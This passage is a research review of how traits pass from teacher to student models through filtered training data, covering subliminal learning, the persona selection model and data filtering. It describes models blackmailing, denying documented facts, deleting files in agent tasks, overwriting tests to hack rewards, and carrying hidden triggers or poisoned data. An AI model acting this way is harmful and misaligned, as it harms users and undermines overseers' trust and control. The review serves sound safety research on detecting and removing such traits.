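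For censorship, the teacher was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The student was a small pretrained Llama model. The table shows the blackmail rate for the first pair and, for the second, the share of documented facts the model actively denied in its answers to 90 test questions.

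| | Blackmail | Facts denied |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | About 100% | About 44% |
| Student before training | 4.7% | About 1% |
| Trained on the teacher's answers | 25.8% | Over 30% |
| Same, with the related prompts deleted | 26.2% | About 35% |
| Same, with another model's answers to related prompts | 8.7% | About 5% |

For blackmail, the related prompts were the 844 that appeared to involve roleplay, or 4.2% of the total. Deleting them had no effect. Replacing Gemma's answers with those of a Qwen chat model, which blackmailed 2% of the time, undid about four-fifths of the increase in blackmail.

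Some of that increase may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from Gemma. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training even when the data are entirely benign. But that erosion can't easily explain the difference between deleting and replacing, because both students were fine-tuned on nearly the same data.

Deletion failed more strikingly for censorship, since a classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 rollouts as touching on sensitive Chinese subjects. The student must have learned its denials from answers about other subjects.

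The data contained no related prompts whose answers could be replaced, so the researcher wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them, making up about 3% of the training set. Training with honest answers from Gemma 3 lowered the denial rate to about 5%, while training with Qwen's own answers to the same prompts raised it to 48%, roughly the teacher's level.

### Transfers that failed

Not every student acquired every trait. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Gemma 4's answers blackmailed in at most 1% of rollouts. It engaged with the scenario, but in one published example it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal.

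The small Llama model also failed to acquire blackmail, but that is weak evidence about inheritance. In the most workable version of the test, nearly half of its outputs turned into gibberish, and only 1 of the 30 scored rollouts in the goal-conflict scenario counted as blackmail. In an earlier version, it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of various characters, and the one case the autorater flagged as blackmail was an email in which the executive threatened his mistress.

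The researcher could not test date doubt because none of the candidate teachers questioned the date of 64 documents from 2026. As a check, the researcher also tried three newer Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Flash, in which Google DeepMind had found the trait. None of them questioned the date either. The test was probably too small or too easy to bring out the trait, so the only evidence on it still comes from Google DeepMind.

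### How one habit can carry another

Google DeepMind's interpretation of the blackmail result is that Gemini tends to roleplay, and that a student model that learns this tendency also learns to blackmail. The scenario resembles a thriller, with a secret, a threat and a deadline, so a model inclined to play whatever part it is given may carry out the blackmail.

On this reading, roleplay is correlated with blackmail, though in most conversations it is harmless or even what the user asked for. A filter that searches for threats would not remove an answer written in the voice of a pirate. Lists of forbidden content don't help much, because someone first has to guess which harmless behavior is connected to the harmful one. Google DeepMind found the roleplay prompts partly by guessing which subsets might matter.

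The reading better explains why replacing the roleplay answers works than why deleting them fails. Deleting them should have removed the tendency if it appeared only there, so it must also appear in Gemini's other answers, perhaps as a readiness to accept an imagined premise, but too faintly for the autorater to label it roleplay. This is plausible, but nobody has identified the answers responsible.

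Similarly, mild examples of a behavior can teach a student stronger forms of it. A student might learn from many slightly exasperated replies that exasperation is normal, then express much more of it under pressure. The replication's stricter filter is some evidence against this, since deleting nearly a thousand additional mild examples barely helped. The evidence isn't conclusive because all three passes used the same judge, so anything it consistently scores as neutral, such as excessive apology, would have stayed in the data.

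### When deletion does work

In July 2026, four researchers, two of whom had also worked on the Google DeepMind study, tested deletion on a broader set of behaviors, with mixed results. They started with a deliberately easy case, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated questions. They then had a language model score all 12,000 examples and deleted the 6,000 with the worst scores, which included 97% of the bad advice. This lowered the rate to zero, while deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered it only to 13.9%.

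The same methods mostly failed on an ordinary SFT dataset. The researchers studied habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid or presenting both sides of a question. For each habit, they ranked 25,000 Olmo training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. This generally worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random. Refusal was the exception and became less common.

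The financial advice came from a single source with a recognizable subject, and nothing in the harmless conversations taught the model to misbehave. The ordinary habits had no such source and appeared even in a model trained only on coding problems, so the researchers suspect that SFT mostly brings out habits the model already had.

They also replaced training answers with versions that had the bold markers removed, but the model continued to use bold just as often. A reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing bold from the right documents does help, and that the original attempt had covered only the coding data. If so, the replacement failed because it missed the examples that were teaching the model to use bold.

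Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since compared deletion and replacement more systematically in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They selected 2.5% of the SFT data using influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. They then deleted those examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers. Their main tests measured how often four models admitted that a question has no known answer. Rewriting reliably made these admissions more or less common, depending on the new answers, while deleting and reweighting had weak effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one intended.

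The same comparison was repeated for refusals in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The unmodified model scored 79.2% for safety on a set of disguised harmful requests. The score was 78.4% after deleting the examples predicted to weaken refusal, which should have raised it, and also 78.4% after deleting those predicted to strengthen refusal, which should have lowered it.

Rewriting the supposedly strengthening examples as refusals raised the score to 88.0%, while rewriting a random 2.5% as refusals gave only 79.5%. The choice of examples mattered much less when they were rewritten to comply, which lowered the score to 33.4% with the supposedly strengthening examples and 34.6% with random ones.

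Although that score improved, the model's score on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the model refusing too much. A model learns everything a replacement answer contains, so training on a refusal template teaches it to refuse in general unless the data also include examples of when not to refuse.

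### What remains unexplained

Nobody knows which features of an answer still pass a trait to the student model after filtering. Google DeepMind could not tell whether the student generalizes from mild examples or infers a character from the whole set. These methods make it hard to separate the two explanations, because deletion would fail and replacement would succeed under either one.

A newer experiment suggests that the correlated-feature explanation is incomplete. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one Qwen model, one more willing than the other to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and technology questions, and students from different base models were trained only on the correct answers. In later tests where a business goal conflicted with people's safety, a smaller Qwen student taught by the harm-accepting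 version avoided the harmful option 31% of the time, compared with 59% for one taught by the harm-avoiding version.

Roleplay at least resembles the blackmail scenario, but a correct physics solution has no obvious connection to a decision about human safety. The two teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Replacing the answers can evidently help even when nobody knows what in them carries the behavior. Tang and Yen also report that using the original Qwen model's answers instead made the harm-accepting teacher's student more harm-avoidant without a significant loss of accuracy.

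Some traits transfer less easily. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teacher models with a hidden rule to refuse whenever a trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, though they inherited broader properties. A behavior that affects only a few unusual prompts may leave too little trace in a teacher's other answers for students to learn it. That would fit the finding that blackmail, which many subsets of Gemini's data could produce, was harder to isolate than doubt about the date.

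The results on censorship conflict. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* describes a test in which CTGT, a San Francisco AI lab, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favorable to China. The model trained on its outputs was expected to inherit some of this behavior but did not.

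The replication's student denied a third of the facts, even though its training data contained almost no sensitive Chinese content. This weakens some readers' view that CTGT's result was unsurprising because its data contained none. The two experiments used different teachers, students and prompts. Early follow-up work on the replication suggests that answers about politics in general may transfer the censorship, in which case answers to non-political prompts would transfer less of it. Training both students on both sets of answers would show whether the data or the student explains the different results.

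## Learning from another model's output

A student can acquire a trait from text that has no subject. The experiments that gave subliminal learning its name showed this with lists of numbers, whereas the students in the last section's experiments trained on ordinary answers, whose wording could have carried a hint of the teacher's character.

### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, and Nature published a version of it in April 2026. They instructed one copy of a chat model, the teacher, to love owls, using a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). They then asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and it answered with more numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. They filtered out every reply that broke a strict format. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the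 student, on the remaining lists without the owl prompt, and asked it about its favorite animal in many different wordings.

The student's preference for owls rose substantially above the original model's. It was also higher than that of a control student trained on numbers the same model generated without the owl prompt, so training on number lists alone can't explain the change. Other animals and several kinds of tree gave the same result.

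Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, a model made broadly harmful by fine-tuning on insecure code. Students trained on its numbers became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through computer code and through written reasoning on math problems. In the math experiment, the researchers kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning, but the misaligned teacher's student still gave misaligned answers, while the control students did not. In the perfect-labels experiment, by contrast, much of the kept reasoning openly discussed the faulty tests.

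Cloud and colleagues checked whether a better filter might have caught signs of the trait in the lists. They asked language models to classify the data, gave models examples to learn from, and read many lists themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Most other models couldn't learn the teacher's traits from its output, which is also evidence against a hidden message. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. This restriction applies to narrow data such as number lists. With ordinary prompts, traits such as blackmail can pass between model families.

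### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem about the simplest case, in which the teacher and student start from identical weights and the student takes one sufficiently small gradient step toward imitating the teacher's outputs. That step moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever inputs the training data contain.

A short calculation for squared error gives the idea. Let D be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. For a given set of prompts, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JD. With a small step size η, training the student to close this gap changes its weights by:

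Δ = η JᵀJD

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's change is:

D · Δ = η ‖JD‖²

This is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher and student give the same outputs on those prompts, to this level of approximation. If D came from a training step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, a small step that overlaps with D slightly increases the student's preference for owls too.

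A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how a student can acquire a trait from unrelated training data. The model's output on number prompts is u + v, its preference for owls is u, and both weights start at zero. Raising u to 0.1 gives the teacher a preference for owls and also raises its number output to 0.1. The student trains only on number prompts. To match the teacher's output of 0.1, gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally, to 0.05 each. The student's preference for owls is now 0.05, half the teacher's, although no training example involved owls. If the preference instead depended on a third weight that number prompts don't affect, the student would match the numbers without acquiring the preference.

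The theorem covers only one small training step and does not establish how large the effect is, while real fine-tuning takes many steps. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student learned to recognize digits without training on images of digits or on the outputs that correspond to digits. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) review later work on such classifiers, which found that the overlap persists over many steps and that compatible output layers can substitute for identical starting weights.

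### A teacher that deletes files

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* tests whether a harmful habit, deleting things, can pass to an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. The resulting model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including forms of "delete", "purge" and "wipe".

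The researchers did this three times with different random seeds. The filter kept 64, 245 and 127 plans, a total of 436 out of 1,200. They trained a student on each set and gave each student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, which it could delete or instead archive or flag for review.

Two controls used the same procedure with other teachers. One teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the original 150 tasks with every destructive tool swapped for a reversible one. The researchers also ran a multi-step test, in which the agent could look things up before acting and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

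| | One step: chose a destructive action first | Several steps: chose a destructive action first | Several steps: destroyed something by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the rise in the one-step test came from a writing style unrelated to deletion. All three teachers wrote terse plans that committed to an action immediately, and a student that copies this style will sometimes commit to a destructive action. When the agents could investigate first, the control students chose destructive actions almost as rarely as the original model, but the deleting teacher's student still chose them in a quarter of trials.

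The researchers then added a second filter, a language model told to flag any hint of disposal. It removed one more plan, a call to a record-purging tool that the keyword filter had missed. Transfer did not fall, and the new students averaged 41.8% on the one-step test, compared with 35.5% before. Results vary too much between runs to conclude that the extra filtering increased transfer. The three original students scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and removing that single plan coincided with a rise from 8.8% to 27.8% in one of them.

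Despite the inherited habit, the students nearly always complied when the instructions forbade destruction. The researchers made another teacher that was destructive mainly when a trigger phrase appeared. It chose a destructive action first in 18% to 64% of trials with the phrase and 6% to 12% without it, but its students inherited none of this behavior. Only half of that teacher's training examples were destructive, so its habit may have been too weak to pass on. Conditional behaviors can transfer in other setups, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that an attacker could plant one through training data that looks harmless when audited on its own.

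The researchers could not find what transmitted the deletion habit. Style probably did not, because the control teachers wrote in the same style. The actions in the plans probably did not either, because they were slightly milder than those in the reversible-action teacher's plans. A student that copied them should have become more cautious.

The filter itself may also be part of the cause. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, but at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. In the run that lost the most plans, only 22 of the 60 prompts had any left. An auditor who read the remaining plans one at a time would find nothing wrong, because any information added by the filter would lie in which plans are missing. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models it kept most of the plans and the students still became more destructive.

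### A vector that affects both owls and digits

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation of the number experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations to shift the model's behavior, for example toward talking about cats. The researchers argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns this vector from the numbers the teacher writes.

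They calculated the teacher's vector by comparing activations h on the same prompts x with and without the trait:

v = average over x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

When researchers removed this vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the prompt and added only the vector, the numbers still passed on the preference. Fine-tuning had also shifted the student's activations in a direction similar to the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

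On this explanation, the vector for loving cats makes the model more likely to mention cats and, by accident, more likely to write certain digits. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves the digits. The student learns to predict those digits by acquiring the vector, which also makes it like cats. Another model has different accidental links, so training on the same digits doesn't give it the same preference. Blank and colleagues checked this by adding an Olmo model's own trait vectors to the model while it predicted numbers written by a Qwen teacher. Its predictions got worse.

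The explanation also connects the theorem to the main experiment. A teacher with an owl prompt has the same weights as the student, so the student has no different weights to move toward. But adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing some constants inside the model. If the prompt acts like such a vector, the teacher behaves like a slightly altered copy of the student, which is the case the theorem covers.

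Blank and colleagues could partly predict which traits would transfer. For 16 animals, they measured how often the vector alone made the original model name the animal. This rate had a correlation of 0.75 with how often a trained student named it. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector never made the original model name the animal, and no student acquired the preference. Students learned even random vectors, but these produced no recognizable trait.

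Two other findings fit this account. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the effect considerably stronger, which would be expected if the effect depends on accidental links. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that traced most of the signal to the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different next words or digits.

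The vector doesn't fully explain the student's preference for cats. In Qwen, adding the vector to the original model did not reproduce the full preference, and the results were less clear after ten passes through the data than after two.

### Does it depend on low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments trained only a small add-on to the model, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts it:

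W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here α is a scaling constant. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how complicated the adjustment can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank and found that the effect peaks in the middle. The untrained Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it gave these results:

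| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that preferences did not transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, although the student sometimes learned a weak version of the vector.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-8 student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. A developer who tests a student under the wrong prompt could miss an inherited trait.

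The word "artifact" is fair for animal preferences in open language models, but the effect could still do harm because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models, including through commercial services. It's also unclear whether the word applies to every case. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is undisclosed, and their theorem doesn't require low-rank updates. For a developer who trains all of a language model's weights, though, the number experiments are weak evidence of a problem.

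### Selection without a biased author

A biased teacher need not write any of the training data. Jürß and Liò describe a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues that starts from an existing collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. A model with a trait prompt then scores the pairs. The method keeps a pair if the prompt makes the model favor the better answer more strongly than it otherwise would:

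log p(better | trait prompt) − log p(worse | trait prompt) > log p(better) − log p(worse)

Each kept pair slightly favors the trait, though it may look unrelated to it. Aden-Ali and colleagues call their explanation log-linearity. Roughly, if a prompt's effects on log-probabilities are additive, many slight biases add up during training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) classifies this method as a variant of subliminal learning in which the teacher selects data instead of generating it. Weak transfer also occurred between model families, which accidental links within a single model don't readily explain.

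In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher with a random number generator, which they used to fill in the replies to 19,990 prompts asking for more numbers. The data therefore contained no trait. They first trained Llama-3.2-1B on all of it, then estimated whether training on each number pushed the model toward or away from naming elephants as its favorite animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same data, but gave a weight of zero to the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from elephants.

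The original model named elephants 17% of the time, and the new one named them 80% of the time. The same procedure raised cats from 2% to 54% and wolves from 4% to 45%, but snakes and orangutans reached only 6% to 8%. Leaving out only 10% of the numbers raised elephants to 50%. Leaving out numbers at random had no noticeable effect, and leaving out the numbers that favored elephants reduced the rate to almost zero.

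The effect was spread across many of the numbers. Long and Paulo sorted the numbers into ten equal groups by their estimated push toward elephants and left out one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% without the group that pushed most toward elephants to 50% without the group that pushed most away from them.

If filtering is described as giving each example a weight of 0 or 1 in the loss, the curator's choice of weights is a source of information even when every example is meaningless. Long and Paulo chose the numbers for their effect on one specific answer. A filter whose choices have no connection to that answer should act more like random omission, so their result doesn't mean that ordinary filters regularly create new traits. Their method also worked much less well when they estimated the pushes from the original model instead of one already trained on the numbers,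 raising the rate of elephant answers only to about 25% to 28%. Which numbers were useful also changed with the random seed and the order of the data. Long and Paulo call their work a preliminary note and say they are unsure why the method works.

A developer seems more likely to pass on a model's behaviors by accident when they use that model to score the training data and keep the highest-scoring examples. The scores could reflect the model's own tendencies as well as the quality of the examples.

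### How often the effect appears

Africa and Mani (2026) had trouble producing subliminal learning. They planned to include it in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study of how other training methods affect unwanted traits. They tried to transfer preferences in 25 runs, using five models with five seeds each. The preference rose more than 5% above its starting level in fewer than 20% of the runs (at most four), and they dropped the topic from the study.

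Other researchers succeed more often, partly because they have learned which settings to use. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found some transfer in every kind of data they tried, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories, but its strength varied widely. After training on the news summaries, the student of a teacher that loved whales named whales nearly every time, while the student of a teacher that loved giraffes showed no change.

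Some apparent failures may come from testing for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on one teacher's output changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colors. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), another answer gained more than the teacher's favorite, and it was often a similar one. For example, training on the output of a teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Nief and colleagues noticed that their wolf students often named the wolverine, which they did not count. A curator who tests only for the teacher's exact behavior could miss a related one.

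It is also hard to know what the student has acquired. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher might have learned to like owls or only to think of them. The difference hardly matters for a favorite animal, but it would matter for violence, since a model that brings up violence more often need not approve of it.

This research mostly uses animals, colors and trees because they are easy to count. They are poor stand-ins for behavior that a developer would want to remove, especially behavior that depends on the situation. The misaligned teachers and the deletion experiment are more relevant, but the deletion results varied so much between runs that a developer can't use them to estimate the risk in another system.

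### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

The deletion experiment suggests examining a dataset as a whole, because checks on individual plans had found almost nothing. Jürß and Liò tried this on text datasets whose teachers had hidden biases toward subjects such as Catholicism or New York City. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the corresponding numbers for an unbiased model's answer, and averaged the differences. They then found the 20 terms closest to the result. When they used a clean copy of the teacher for comparison, these terms included one related to the true bias for 97% of the datasets, and one related to a given other bias 7% of the time. Without a clean copy, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method identifies a topic but doesn't show whether the dataset favors or opposes it.

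Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, starts with several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks. A developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and records the change in its weights, Δ₁ to Δₘ. If a trait affects everything the teacher writes, it should contribute about equally to every change. The contribution from useful skills should vary more, because summarizing news and solving math problems require different skills.

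STIFLE therefore looks for a direction that is consistent across the changes. It takes their average, Δ̄, and divides out their spread, which the matrix S records:

û = S⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length 1

Suppose three datasets change a trait by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 and a skill by 2, 6 and 10. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the plain average points mostly toward the skill. Dividing each average by its variance (0.02 for the trait and about 10.7 for the skill) gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely toward the trait.

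Egan and colleagues prove that this works if the trait is much more consistent than any skill, if the amounts of trait and skill are unrelated across datasets, and if the parts specific to each task roughly cancel out. To remove the trait, the developer subtracts the part of a student's weight change that lies along û:

new change = Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û

The method removes none of the part along û when α = 0 and all of it when α = 1. Egan and colleagues tested it on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B. For each student they treated, they estimated û from nine students trained on other tasks. In every case they report, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference with little or no loss of performance on the task.

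Larger values of α help identify an unknown trait. Above about α = 5, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, and even named it as its least favorite animal. A developer who saw owls mentioned in such answers would have reason to test for a preference for owls. Above about 8, the output became incoherent.

STIFLE always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to judge what the direction represents. It also requires several varied datasets from one teacher. Egan and colleagues tested it on only one model, with rank-8 LoRA and the same trait prompt for every task. They have not tested it on behaviors that appear only under certain conditions. Such a behavior might affect some datasets and not others, and STIFLE would then treat it as a skill.

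## Choosing the starting model

A model can already have an excluded behavior before it sees the first demonstration. Developers usually start from a base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, and its pretraining text includes sales pitches, forum quarrels and novels about murderous computers. The tendencies it learned from that text, called its pretraining prior, determine what it does when the demonstrations don't make clear how to act. A curator who inspects only the demonstrations can't see these tendencies.

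### Demonstrations that fit two dispositions

Suppose a shop trains a sales assistant on 1,000 answers from its best staff. In every answer, the recommended product suits the customer and also earns the shop the most money. The answers therefore fit two dispositions equally well: S, recommending what suits the customer, and P, recommending what earns the most. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after training:

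odds of S to P after training = odds before training × product of [p(answer | S) / p(answer | P)] over all the answers

If both dispositions give each recorded answer a probability of 0.9, every ratio is 1, and the product of a thousand such ratios is also 1. A base model that starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of S therefore keeps its 80% chance of S, and one that starts at 1 to 4 keeps its 20% chance. The two models would look identical on the training questions but behave differently when a customer's best choice is a cheap product.

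A single answer that separates the dispositions shifts the odds between them more than the other thousand answers do. Suppose a salesperson recommends a cheap kettle over an expensive one, an answer with a probability of 0.9 under S and 0.05 under P. The ratio is 18, so the less promising base model's odds of S rise from 1:4 to 18:4, an 82% chance. Another such answer raises it to 99%.

In these terms, deleting a pushy answer sets its ratio to 1, which leaves the odds where pretraining set them, while replacing it with the kettle answer multiplies them by 18. A person who knew the curator had deleted all the pushy answers could guess what the curator wanted, but nobody tells the model that those answers existed.

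Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, discuss the view that fine-tuning works roughly like updating the odds of different dispositions, though they consider its strict form somewhat too strong for the evidence. A neural network doesn't keep a list of dispositions and multiply their odds, but the comparison does explain why another thousand demonstrations of the same kind may change nothing.

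### A character with other traits

The persona selection model applies this reasoning to whole characters. To predict text well, a model has to predict what the people in the text will do, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training refines one of these characters, the assistant. Each example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that prompt that way, and the model then plays that character in situations the examples didn't cover. A set of answers could therefore contain none of the behavior the curators removed and still fit a character who has it.

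The best evidence comes from fine-tuning on a narrow task that changes the model's behavior well beyond that task. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start expressing a wish to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's program is more likely to be malicious in other ways, though nothing about insecure code requires it. Fine-tuning on the same answers doesn't make the model broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. This fits the theory, because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice.

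Models can also pick up behavior from statements about a character. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training contained no demonstrations of this.

Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strengthens or suppresses the broad misalignment. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In another test, Anthropic experimenters began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about a secret goal. The model completed it with making paperclips, the stock example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI takeover. It seems very unlikely that the model learned this from a fine-tuning example.

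Other results are harder for the theory to explain. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal chances. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's predictions of text outside the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may also affect this other text, but they leave open whether the assistant character accounts for everything a model does. They also expect that much longer post-training could weaken the theory.

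They attribute other oddities, such as a model contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, to the model playing its character badly. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The larger problem for a curator is that the theory rarely identifies the character in advance. After Google DeepMind found that roleplay answers passed on blackmail, it was easy to describe a character who would both roleplay and blackmail, but the theory alone would not have picked out those 540 prompts.

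### Documents that only describe a behavior

If statements about an assistant can change its behavior, ordinary pretraining text about AI might do so too. Anthropic's 2025 study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) tested this with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two large sets of documents, one describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained a demonstration of a hack.

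Hu and colleagues continued training several pretrained models on one of two sets of documents, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone with known faults. The examples in the test prompt were all benign. In the largest model, called XL, the hacking rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents that described hacking and fell to 3.5% after training on the other set. In a Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the hacking documents and fell to 2.9% with the others. The hacking documents did not raise the rate in one of the other models, and Hu and colleagues don't know why.

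Hu and colleagues also observed a rarer and more serious hack, overwriting the test. They gave the Haiku models a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers, then gave them programming problems with a flaw in the grading code. The model trained on hacking documents tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents, and was the only one that ever succeeded.

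More realistic post-training removed most of these effects. After SFT or reinforcement learning of the kind used for production models, attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or close to it, and the increase in deception disappeared in all but one variant. The models still hacked slightly more on the ordinary tasks after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences may be noise. The documents describing an honest Claude still lowered hacking after reinforcement learning but had no effect after SFT.

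Another experiment, by Hu and colleagues, suggests that a model can keep a tendency without showing it. They took models that showed very little interest in reward after SFT and trained them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more afterwards, but those that had been trained on the hacking documents before SFT reasoned about reward far more often. A test run straight after SFT would have missed this difference.

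Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The models were trained on 92 to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these documents, with three passes through them, which is much more concentrated exposure than a normal web crawl would give. Both sets of documents also made the models somewhat worse at writing correct programs.

### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

A developer who suspects that the unwanted behaviors come from the pretraining text could filter that text instead of the demonstrations. This works well for knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) did the same at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level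 data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It removed single tokens, so a document could lose one sentence and keep the rest. All three papers trained new models from scratch.

| | Effect on the target knowledge | Cost to other abilities | Under later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Chance level when the model rated each answer separately | None observed outside biology | Resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text |
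| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | No significant drop | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | About chance level on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology | Recovery took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |

Unlearning, the comparison in the last row, means fine-tuning a finished model to erase what it knows. These methods tend to hide knowledge more than remove it. O'Brien and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of these methods, but their filtered models still lacked the knowledge after such fine-tuning.

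Rathi and Radford also measured the effect of filtering in terms of computing power. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both gaps grew with model size.

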